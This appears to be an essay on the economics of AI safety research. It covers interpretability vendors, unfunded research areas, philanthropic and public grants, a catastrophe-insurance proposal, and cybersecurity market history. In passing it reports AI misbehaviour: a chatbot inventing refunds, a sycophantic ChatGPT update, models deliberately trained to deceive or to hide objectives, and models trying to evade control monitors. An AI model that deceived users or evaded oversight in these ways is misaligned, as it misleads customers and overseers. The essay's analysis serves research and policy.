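Halfway through a reply, the activation is (1.9, 2.4). The first two directions reproduce it exactly, with weights of 1.9 and 2.4. The third direction with a weight of 3 gives (1.8, 2.4), which is off by 0.1 in the first coordinate. If λ is 0.1, the exact description scores 0 + 0.1 × 4.3 = 0.43 and the one using only the third direction scores 0.01 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.31. Training minimises this score, so the network learns to describe this activation with the third direction.

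People label each direction by reading the passages where its weight is highest, guessing what they have in common and testing the guess on new passages. They can also raise the weight artificially and watch what the model does. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million directions on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed its weight at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

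The retailer could use d₃ as an alarm that flags any reply where the weight exceeds 2. Suppose 1,000 test conversations include 50 invented refunds and 100 genuine ones. The alarm catches 45 of the invented refunds but also flags 90 of the genuine ones, because d₃ represents promising a refund, whether or not the retailer owes it. Somebody still has to compare the 135 flagged replies with the refund policy, but that is much less work than checking all 1,000 conversations.

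The retailer could change this behaviour by subtracting 3 × d₃ from the activation while the chatbot is writing. That leaves (0.1, 0) and makes the chatbot less likely to promise a refund. The chatbot may also stop offering refunds to customers who are entitled to them, so the retailer would have to test for that before using the change.

### Three groups of buyers

Developers want to know why a model has learned an unwanted behaviour and which part of its training to change. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive behaviour. OpenAI had tested the update but learned of the problem from users. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* presents this as a case where a developer had little idea what it was changing inside its own model.

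Goodfire has since tried this kind of debugging on models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data and methods. According to Ai2, Goodfire predicted how training on people's preferences would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the wider improvements. Because Ai2's materials are open, Goodfire needed no confidential material. A frontier developer would have to trust a vendor with unreleased models and data, and it can often give the work to its own interpretability team instead.

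Companies that use AI want it to make fewer false statements, or want an explanation they can give to a customer or regulator. They may also want a cheaper way to monitor it. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, Bissell of Goodfire contrasted using a model's internals directly with the expense of having a second language model judge the output. One example was detecting personal data in several languages at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company.

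The price of checking a chatbot's messages with a second model limits what a customer will pay for an alarm that reads the chatbot's activations. If a retailer's chatbot sends 5 million messages a month and each check costs $0.002, the second model costs $120,000 a year. Reading the activations adds little expense because the chatbot has already computed them. The retailer might pay a vendor up to about that much per year for an equally accurate alarm.

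Many companies cannot use these tools because they rent a model over the internet and receive only its answers. The model's owner would have to share the activations or run the tools itself. For now, the customers for these tools are mainly companies that train their own models or run open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Scientists want to learn about the world from models trained on biological data. In an early demonstration of the idea, researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists Prima Mente, a healthcare AI startup, among Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire studied the startup's model, which was trained on epigenetic data describing chemical marks that affect how genes work, and reports finding a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc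 Institute, said Goodfire's tools had helped his team extract new biological concepts from its DNA model, Evo 2. The collaboration with the Mayo Clinic also aims to find out what genomics models have learned.

Biomarker discovery is an unusually good market for interpretability because scientists can check a biomarker on new patients without trusting the tool that suggested it. But the buyer is paying for a medical discovery, so any safety benefit is a side effect, and it depends on whether the same methods also work on language models and agents.

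### What investors and customers have paid Goodfire

Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, and AI Engineer puts its total funding above $200 million. Anthropic joined the 2025 round, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Goodfire's announcement called interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable and steerable.

Much less is public about what customers pay. Goodfire's "partners" can be paying customers, research collaborators or both. Snorkel AI's latest valuation was about ten times its annualised revenue. At the same ratio, Goodfire would need annual sales of $125 million to match its $1.25 billion valuation, and $500 million to match a price of $5 billion. If Goodfire sells less than that, investors are paying for expected growth, or for researchers and methods they think a larger company will want.

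OpenAI, one such company, considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion after talks that involved its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. That suggests part of the price was for a few people's ideas, which a buyer can value highly even when product sales are small.

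Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way. "Valuable" could mean worth more money or more useful to the world, and outsiders can't easily tell which was the motive. The decision was expensive for investors in the short run, since those who had paid $150 million for about 12% of Goodfire would have received roughly $600 million if they still held that share. Independence also has commercial value, because other developers might hesitate to show their models to a company that OpenAI owned. Scale AI, for example, lost customers after Meta bought a large stake in it.

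In November 2026, Goodfire and OpenAI agreed on a smaller arrangement. Goodfire is one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI, and its researchers will use Goodfire's platform there to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes don't mention a fee, but he thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

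That makes Goodfire more of a supplier than an independent judge. Critics also think OpenAI has given all four organisations too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of them seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Talking to staff matters a great deal for debugging, because someone who recently changed the training data may be able to explain a strange direction quickly.

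### Does interpretability attract money because it sells?

Interpretability was already popular among alignment researchers before Goodfire raised most of its money. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), by a writer who posts as plex, offers a commercial explanation. The space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, and a friend pointed out to plex that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. By analogy, AI developers may support interpretability because it helps them find inefficiencies inside their models and build better products. The researchers believe they are doing pure safety work, but plex worries that they are bringing dangerous systems closer.

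There is decent evidence that interpretability can improve products. For example, plex cites Hyena, an alternative to a standard component of language models that needs less compute, whose designers used interpretability benchmarks to evaluate it. Goodfire also sells its training tool partly as a way to improve the quality of model output. It is much less clear that these gains explain the funding.

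One commenter accepted that much of the work AI companies label as safety has commercial motives and does almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover. But the commenter doubted that interpretability was a good direct investment, and guessed that direct commercial value alone would justify employing fewer than half of the developers' staff who work on catastrophic risks. This is an informed guess at best, since the commenter cited personal experience and gave no figures.

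Developers also have reason to employ the rest, because a safety team reassures employees and recruits and may help with regulation. A developer keeps less of these benefits than of the profit from a better product, since competitors also gain when its safety team reassures regulators. Each developer therefore has reason to fund too little of this work.

Another commenter thought that staffing was the main commercial motive. Interpretability research teaches people skills they can use in well-paid engineering jobs, and developers know how to judge that kind of work. The first commenter doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers hoping to move them to product work, but found it plausible for junior staff at Anthropic. Someone else suggested the reverse, that people who already like engineering may choose interpretability. That could explain why so many researchers enter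 the field, but not why anyone pays them.

Another practical objection was that developing a reliable interpretability method and running it on a large model is expensive, while researchers can often guess which training data will improve a benchmark score. Interpretability may be more useful for subtle safety problems, where such guesses fail.

Investors have put in most of Goodfire's $200 million since these commenters doubted its business. This suggests that investors are optimistic about future sales, but only customers' payments could show that the commenters were wrong. OpenAI became interested after security breaches that its staff were struggling to explain, so at least one developer seems to want interpretability for finding out what went wrong as well as for making a model more capable. The analogy is probably more useful for predicting which tools companies will build than for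 explaining why the field has any money. In a later review of the essay, plex mostly stood by the claim that interpretability is not enough to save the world and could speed up AI development.

### How far buyers can trust the tools

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) observed that the field's successes were multiplying while outsiders' reactions still ranged from scepticism to dismissal. Some of the doubts come from interpretability researchers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which Potts co-wrote, compared ways of detecting concepts in a model and steering its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both, and asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt steered the model better than any other method tested.

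Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar disappointment when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). A linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples, worked better than sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. But a probe has to be trained on examples of the problem, so it is less useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

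The directions can also be unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the directions reappeared in another run. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activations, so they could be missing up to 35%. A label may also be wrong for an unusual passage even if it fits every passage somebody checked.

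These results are from 2024 and 2025 and concern one family of methods, and a vendor can sell probes if they work better. Still, the results give buyers a good reason to compare any interpretability product with a careful prompt and a simple probe before paying for it. The retailer can make this comparison in a week by counting false refund promises. A developer can remove the suspect training examples, retrain the model and see whether the unwanted behavior disappears.

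An explanation is harder to check than a drop in errors. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and an interpretability tool attributes the decision to a direction labelled "unstable income". If the direction tracks the applicant's postcode instead, the bank will give the applicant a false reason and may miss illegal discrimination. The bank could test the label by changing the postcode in otherwise identical applications, but few buyers have the expertise to design such tests for every explanation. Independent audits don't yet solve this problem. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that an auditor found no exceptions, but that kind of audit covers how a company protects its customers' data and systems, not whether its explanations are right.

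Tools that check a model for hidden dangerous goals are the hardest for developers to judge as a purchase. If a tool finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or the goal may lie in the part of the activations that the tool doesn't capture. Researchers can plant a goal in a test model and see whether the tool finds it. This is useful evidence, but a goal that arises during ordinary training may look different inside the model. Until there is a better test, these tools will remain credence goods, meaning that buyers can't verify their quality even after using them.

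## Research that no customer pays for

Customers buy guardrails, training data, evaluations and some interpretability tools. Five other kinds of safety research have almost no buyers: alignment theory, the safety of interacting AI systems, deliberately built examples of misaligned models, governance research, and replications and negative results. The reasons differ somewhat for each.

### Why each kind lacks a buyer

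A published theorem about corrigibility is free to everyone and may only help with systems that don't exist yet. Some theorists also want to replace today's methods of building AI. Under one proposal, guaranteed safe AI, a system would come with a formal proof that its risk stays below a set level. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that demonstrably safe systems may at first be simpler and less capable than others, so a developer that used the theory might have a worse product to sell. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of mathematical research into what an agent is, has moved away from it because it doubted significant results would come in time.

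Formal verification, a related technique in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification, does attract venture capital. Investors in startups such as Sequent and &Truth are mostly backing proofs about ordinary software. A bank can specify that its payment program must never send the same payment twice, and may pay for a proof. Nobody can yet specify as exactly what it means for an AI agent to do no serious harm. Better proof tools may help alignment theorists, but the bank isn't paying for research into what they should prove.

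The natural buyer of research on the safety of interacting AI systems may profit from the failures it would prevent. If two petrol stations let AI agents set their prices, and the agents learn to keep both prices high, drivers lose money, but neither station has a reason to buy research that would stop it. Delaney and colleagues note signs of such collusion among much simpler fuel-pricing algorithms. When two companies' self-driving cars collide, both companies lose, but each can blame the other. Testing a solution may also require both companies' systems, which competitors may not want to share.

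Researchers deliberately build misaligned models to study misalignment, much as biologists give mice diseases to study them. They might train a small model to deceive its users, then check whether ordinary safety training removes the deception. In one well-known experiment, safety training mostly failed to remove it. A developer could learn a lot from this work, but the results may alarm the public, give regulators evidence for new rules, and help a court find the developer negligent by showing that it knew of the danger.

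Governments and companies buy policy advice, but a developer is unlikely to pay for a study of whether the law should restrict developers, and any government can use a published study for free. Alexander Berger, interviewed in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), thinks philanthropy is well suited to causes without "a clear market constituency".

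Replications and negative results mainly save other people from wasting money. Suppose 20 teams are each about to spend $200,000 on a method that doesn't work. A replication costing $500,000 would save them $4 million, but no team would pay more than $200,000 for it, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A company that sells the method has even less reason to fund the replication. Google DeepMind did publish its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, but it had needed those results to plan its own research.

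### What developers published up to 2024

Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, and included papers aimed at preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They put each of the 80 papers in the one category that fitted best:

| Area | Papers | Share | Expected change in developers' effort |
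|---|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Safety by design, including alignment theory | 2 | 3% | Continued neglect |
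| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 | 1% | Continued neglect |
| Interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% | Continued neglect |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

The forecasts in the last column come from three questions about each area:

- **Reputation:** Would the research attract customers and staff, or prevent an embarrassing incident?
- **Regulation:** Would it help the company comply with rules, or encourage governments to write new ones?
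- **Usefulness:** Would it make the company's AI better at what customers want?

Human feedback makes chatbots less offensive, helps them avoid output that the law may prohibit, and makes them much more helpful. Deliberately misaligned models, by contrast, can cause alarm, invite regulation and add little to any product.

Delaney and colleagues did not analyze the values of a company's leaders and staff, because it was unclear how these would affect which research areas it chose. Values may still have mattered, since Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history might explain this better than the commercial incentives that every developer shares.

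Papers are also an imperfect measure of research. Companies may keep work on robustness secret so that attackers cannot learn from it. The count of zero papers on interacting systems is too low, because Google DeepMind had a team working on the subject whose papers the search did not cover.

### How the forecasts have held up

Control research aims to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its code. Delaney and colleagues expected developers to adopt it if outsiders showed it was promising. Redwood Research did much of the early work, and Anthropic and OpenAI now build monitors into their coding agents. Delaney and colleagues had thought control would improve products only by letting companies use AI in more places. That became very valuable once agents could edit databases and run commands. But a commercial monitor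 can succeed by catching ordinary mistakes, while control researchers must also plan for a model that is trying to evade the monitor.

The forecast for interacting systems was about half right. In 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, according to Manifund. Individual awards go up to $1 million over one or two years. A developer is helping to pay, but through a small grant programme for outside researchers that it funds jointly with charities and a government agency. The attack on Hugging Face has since given developers a stronger reason to study how agents behave together.

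Anthropic has continued to build misaligned models for research. In 2025 it trained one to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to identify it. Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic might continue this research even against its commercial incentives, so its persistence is only weak evidence that other developers will do the same.

Safety by design still depends heavily on grants and public money. ARIA has committed £59 million to a programme on guaranteed safe AI. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute, led by Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A new count of papers would test the forecasts better than these individual cases.

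### Harm from systems already in use

Developers also publish little about some harms their current products may cause. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. Only 4% of the companies' safety papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes issues in deployed systems, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and hallucinations.

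These percentages may be too low, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords and would have missed papers that used other terms. Developers also fix many problems without publishing, and they have a financial reason to reduce hallucinations. Research on persuasive or addictive chatbots is a better example of a missing market. A developer that studies whether its chatbot is addictive may produce evidence for a lawsuit, and fixing the problem may mean that people use the product less.

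Universities do not have this conflict of interest, but they covered these problems only slightly more often. One likely reason is that developers hold the records of what users ask and how models respond, and a research grant cannot make them share those records. Strauss and colleagues therefore want developers to give outside researchers structured access to data from deployed systems, probably with some legal protection for the developers.

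### Research paid for out of product revenue

A frontier developer can use its product revenue to pay for research that nobody would buy separately. Its subscribers then support alignment research without choosing to, much as American telephone customers once paid for Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T. But AT&T, unlike AI developers, had a regulated monopoly for most of that time, so its customers could not easily switch to a cheaper company that did no basic research.

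Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion and costs of $9.5 billion that it cannot easily cut, and spends the remaining $500 million on long-term safety research. If a price war reduces revenue by 3%, or $300 million, the research budget falls by 60% unless investors cover the difference.

Investors have paid for a lot of developers' research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about 150% of its revenue. Even if all of that revenue had gone to research, investors would have had to pay for about a third of it. Such a company must keep growing to raise more money, and Trout argues that this pushes it towards research with quick returns. Reducing hallucinations wins customers, but reducing the chance of a rare catastrophe gives no reliable advantage over a competitor.

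Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many experts wanted more of it, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. This is fairly weak evidence because the experts were giving opinions about priorities, not reporting what their employers spent.

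OpenAI's Superalignment team is a clearer example of how insecure internal funding can be. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and disbanded it the following year. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, moved to Anthropic to continue similar research. Some of the work survived only because another developer was willing to pay for it.

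Suppliers to the AI industry have also started to support research. Manifund reports that Mercor, a training-data vendor, has committed $5 million to a safety fund, about 0.2% of its annualised revenue. Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Computing power is easier for Nvidia to give than cash because it makes AI chips.

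### How large the grant budgets are

In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field, about twice as much as in 2024. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. It granted Resolution, the new alignment organisation, $160 million. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years.

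Manifund's estimates for some of the largest funders count a wider range of work, including governance:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
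| Astralis Foundation | no estimate | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |

The 13 funders that Manifund compares expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, although this counts some money twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the total. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, so a researcher with grants from both Coefficient and the Fund may depend on one donor for much of their funding.

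The OpenAI Foundation's figure is especially uncertain. The foundation lists "AI resilience" as one of three priority programmes, alongside life sciences and support for civil society. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. It also gives safety researchers no way to apply.

Public programmes are much smaller. The British government's Alignment Project has £27 million in total, far less than Coefficient's single grant to Resolution. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as well as public bodies, and UK AISI has announced its first 60 grants. In the United States, the current round of AI Forge, a DARPA and National Science Foundation programme, offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million each. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have also found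 it hard to keep staff.

But more money does not immediately produce more research. Coefficient says that its staff's time is the main limit on its work, and that AI safety has too few people to work on all the promising projects.

### How far grants depend on AI companies' shares

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

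Berger's figure of about $40 billion a year in new giving comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. The model assumes that both listings go ahead and produce about $370 billion for charity, and that donors spend 10% of it each year. Most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health. If 3% of each year's giving went to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026. If the shares then lost half their value, the amount would fall to about $555 million a year, even if every donor kept their promise.

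Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This describes the expected money better than the money already spent. Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, invested early in Anthropic, but in 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion across all causes that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that other donors provided more than $200 million of Coefficient's 2025 giving, so roughly four-fifths still came from the couple.

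However, the expected money already affects what funders do. Coefficient is expanding the field now partly so that organisations will be ready to use new donations when they come. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Redwood and Epoch will need new grants a year or two after that. If AI shares fall in the meantime, donors may have less to give when these organisations have larger payrolls.

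Donors could weaken this link by selling AI shares early and holding other assets. Funders can also look for donors outside the industry. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and no single donor dominates its budget. Its donors could still lose money if technology shares fell broadly, but Astralis has no direct stake in any developer's success.

### Creating a buyer

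A prize can pay for work that no customer currently orders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering between $5 million and $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections in which frontier developers would help check each other for security risks before a release. But someone has to pay for the inspections before winning the prize, and the prize does not guarantee that the inspections will continue afterwards.

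Trout proposes a more permanent source of demand, a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although it did not fund the research. The law's effect would depend on its details. If it required only about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes, insurers would almost certainly exclude them. The largest developers could also use a captive, an insurance company they own, in which case little would change.

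Trout's preferred version has four main requirements:

- It applies only to the few developers at the frontier.
- It names the catastrophic risks that a policy must cover, such as harm from biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.
- Each developer needs cover of around $2 billion or more.
- The insurer must be financially strong and cannot be a captive.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for 6–10% of the insured amount. The market would probably fail above about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers did not. Either way, a single insurer would probably cover all the frontier developers.

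If one insurer covered several developers, that could solve part of the spillover problem. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $2 billion claim, and a $10 million research project would reduce that chance to 0.8% for all of them for one year. Each developer's expected claims would fall by only $4 million, so none would fund the project alone. An insurer covering all five would fund it, because its expected claims would fall by $20 million.

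American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects nuclear power plants and charges less to plants that do well. An AI insurer might similarly refuse to cover a developer that lacked certain safeguards. It would then have a reason to pay for research into which safeguards work, and perhaps for deliberately misaligned models to test them on.

Insurance against AI catastrophes would be much harder to price than insurance for nuclear plants. Trout concedes that insurers have no useful record of such catastrophes and that developers have most of the expertise. Insurers have priced some rare dangers reasonably well, including nuclear accidents, but they were unprepared for the September 11 attacks. Trout answers that governments did not foresee those attacks either, and that even crude prices based on the scale of a developer's operations would discourage some risky activity.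 A mutual insurer could also borrow engineers from its members, although they might be reluctant to judge their employers harshly.

An insurer that covers the whole industry might prefer not to fund some safety research if courts hold a developer liable only when it falls below normal industry practice. Under that rule, a new safety method can raise the standard and expose every developer that has not adopted it to liability. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

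The limit on cover is a more basic problem. If each accident in the example would cost society $200 billion, the same $10 million project would reduce society's expected losses by $2 billion, but the insurer's by only $20 million. The insurer would refuse a $30 million project with the same effect, although society would gain almost $2 billion from it. Trout thinks that beyond some level, more liability doesn't lead developers to take more precautions, so a high enough limit would do little harm. That is plausible for routine precautions, but less so for research, where a larger budget can pay for additional approaches.

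An insurance mandate would therefore help most with monitoring, evaluations and other research that could soon reduce claims. A corrigibility theorem that might be useful in fifteen years would be as hard to sell to an insurer as to a developer, and Trout still considers public grants essential for exploratory research. Insurance is also least useful for the worst outcomes, because nobody could collect on a policy after a catastrophe that destroys the insurer and the courts.

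## How cybersecurity became a market

An insurance law like the one Trout proposes would make AI developers pay for losses that now fall mostly on other people. Computer security has gone through several such changes since the 1980s, and each brought customers for new products. The research company Gartner forecasts that the world will spend $247.5 billion on security in 2026, up 12.7% at constant exchange rates, according to Software Strategies Blog. A year earlier, Gartner's *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) projected that the market would reach $322 billion by 2029.

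### Who began to bear the losses

The first cybersecurity customers were protecting themselves. In the late 1980s, viruses spread between personal computers on floppy disks and could destroy every file on an infected computer. Owners bought antivirus software, though no law required it. A few years later, companies connected their office networks to the internet, which exposed their internal files to strangers, so the companies bought firewalls to block unwanted connections from outside.

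Online shopping made banks and merchants customers for security products. American law limits a cardholder's loss from credit card fraud to $50, so somebody else has to cover the rest. Card networks usually require the merchant to refund a disputed online purchase. Merchants therefore bought encryption for the connection between the shopper and the website, and software that scores each order for signs of fraud.

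When thieves stole card numbers from a merchant, others bore most of the losses, because the thieves could use the numbers elsewhere. In 2004 the large card networks agreed on a common security standard, PCI DSS, and enforced it by contract. A merchant that ignored it risked fines and could lose the right to accept cards. Merchants then paid for network scans, activity logs and yearly assessments, and many would not have done so otherwise.

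A California law that took effect in 2003 required companies that lost personal data to tell the people affected. Before that, companies could often keep quiet. By 2018, every other US state had a similar law. Companies that lost data now had to pay for notification letters and lawyers, and their customers knew who was responsible. The California law covered only unencrypted data, which gave companies a direct reason to buy encryption.

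Large customers also created demand. If a bank stores records with a software supplier and the supplier leaks them, the bank must still answer to its own clients and regulators, so it asks for evidence of good security before it signs. To avoid losing the contract, the supplier buys an audit, such as the one for the SOC 2 report that Goodfire obtained.

Insurers began selling cover for computer attacks in the late 1990s, taking on part of their customers' losses. Around 2020, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) led to a wave of expensive claims. Many insurers then refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password, so companies bought a second login check to get insured.

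These causes overlapped, and rules were only one of them. Gartner (2025) expected rising threats, larger defence budgets, better awareness and regulatory pressure to keep security spending strong.

### Anderson on who can prevent a loss

People often trace the start of security economics to a talk by Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, according to his *Security Economics* (2012). In the paper behind the talk, *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. Trouble is likely when the party that could protect a system isn't the one that suffers if it fails.

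In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually faced widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Liability had made them spend the money better, so the size of a security budget can be a poor measure of security.

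The economist Hal Varian gave another example. In 2000, attackers took over many people's computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. As Anderson tells it, a computer owner might happily pay $100 to keep viruses out but would hardly pay $1 to stop the machine from attacking Amazon. Suppose an attack uses 10,000 such computers and costs the website $1 million. A $1 program on each computer would prevent the attack for $10,000, but no owner would gain anything by buying one.

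Varian wanted network operators to bear the cost of attacks, since they could press their customers to install protection or include it in the subscription. *Information Security Economics* describes a proposal by Camp and Wolfram for tradable credits for insecure computers, similar to carbon credits. Both proposals would give someone who can prevent an attack a reason to do so.

Anderson also had an explanation for why software companies sold insecure products. A computer platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the company that gets ahead early may win most of the market. It also has to attract outside programmers, who find strict security a nuisance. Releasing early and fixing the problems later was therefore rational. Frontier developers competing to release models first face similar pressure.

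### Whether compliance spending reduces breaches

The evidence is mixed, and it is better for some rules than others. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they passed notification laws, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. Some of that modest benefit may have come from customers who reacted faster once they knew about a breach.

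*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that American healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure did better than those that waited for one, but they benefited less when outside pressure had prompted the investment. This suggests that companies get less from security when they buy it to satisfy a regulator than when they want the protection. However, the study did not assign investments at random, and an organisation that expects trouble may attract both more regulation and more attacks.

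The American retailer Target passed its card-industry assessment in September 2013, and attackers stole about 40 million card numbers from its systems before Christmas. The breach shows that a company can comply with the standard and still be easy to rob. It doesn't show that the standard is useless, since there might have been many more breaches without it.

Who pays for the assessment may also matter. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator. Anderson thought this encouraged vendors to look for the easiest evaluator, much as Gujarat's polluting plants could. He had not seen the scheme work satisfactorily in any of about half a dozen disputed cases. An earlier American scheme, the Orange Book, had its faults, but the government both evaluated the products and relied on the results.

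### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Even a market this large left some widely used software with almost no support. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections for a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or secret keys. The flaw had been in the published code for two years.

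Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, described its finances that month in a post that Zeus News reproduced. OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its foundation had never taken in more than $1 million in a year, and most of its income came from consulting. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL full-time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. CNN reported that all the work on OpenSSL added up to perhaps two full-time jobs. ACM Queue estimated that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time a year, for a codebase of more than half a million lines. The same amount would have bought eight hours at OpenSSL's own consulting rate of $250 an hour.

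OpenSSL had paying customers, including about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. But nearly all the contracts were for a specific result, such as a new feature, rather than for reviewing old code or improving security. American defence agencies had paid for years to get a version of OpenSSL certified for government use. Marquess said this work did nothing for the software's general quality, so compliance money had reached the project without making it much safer.

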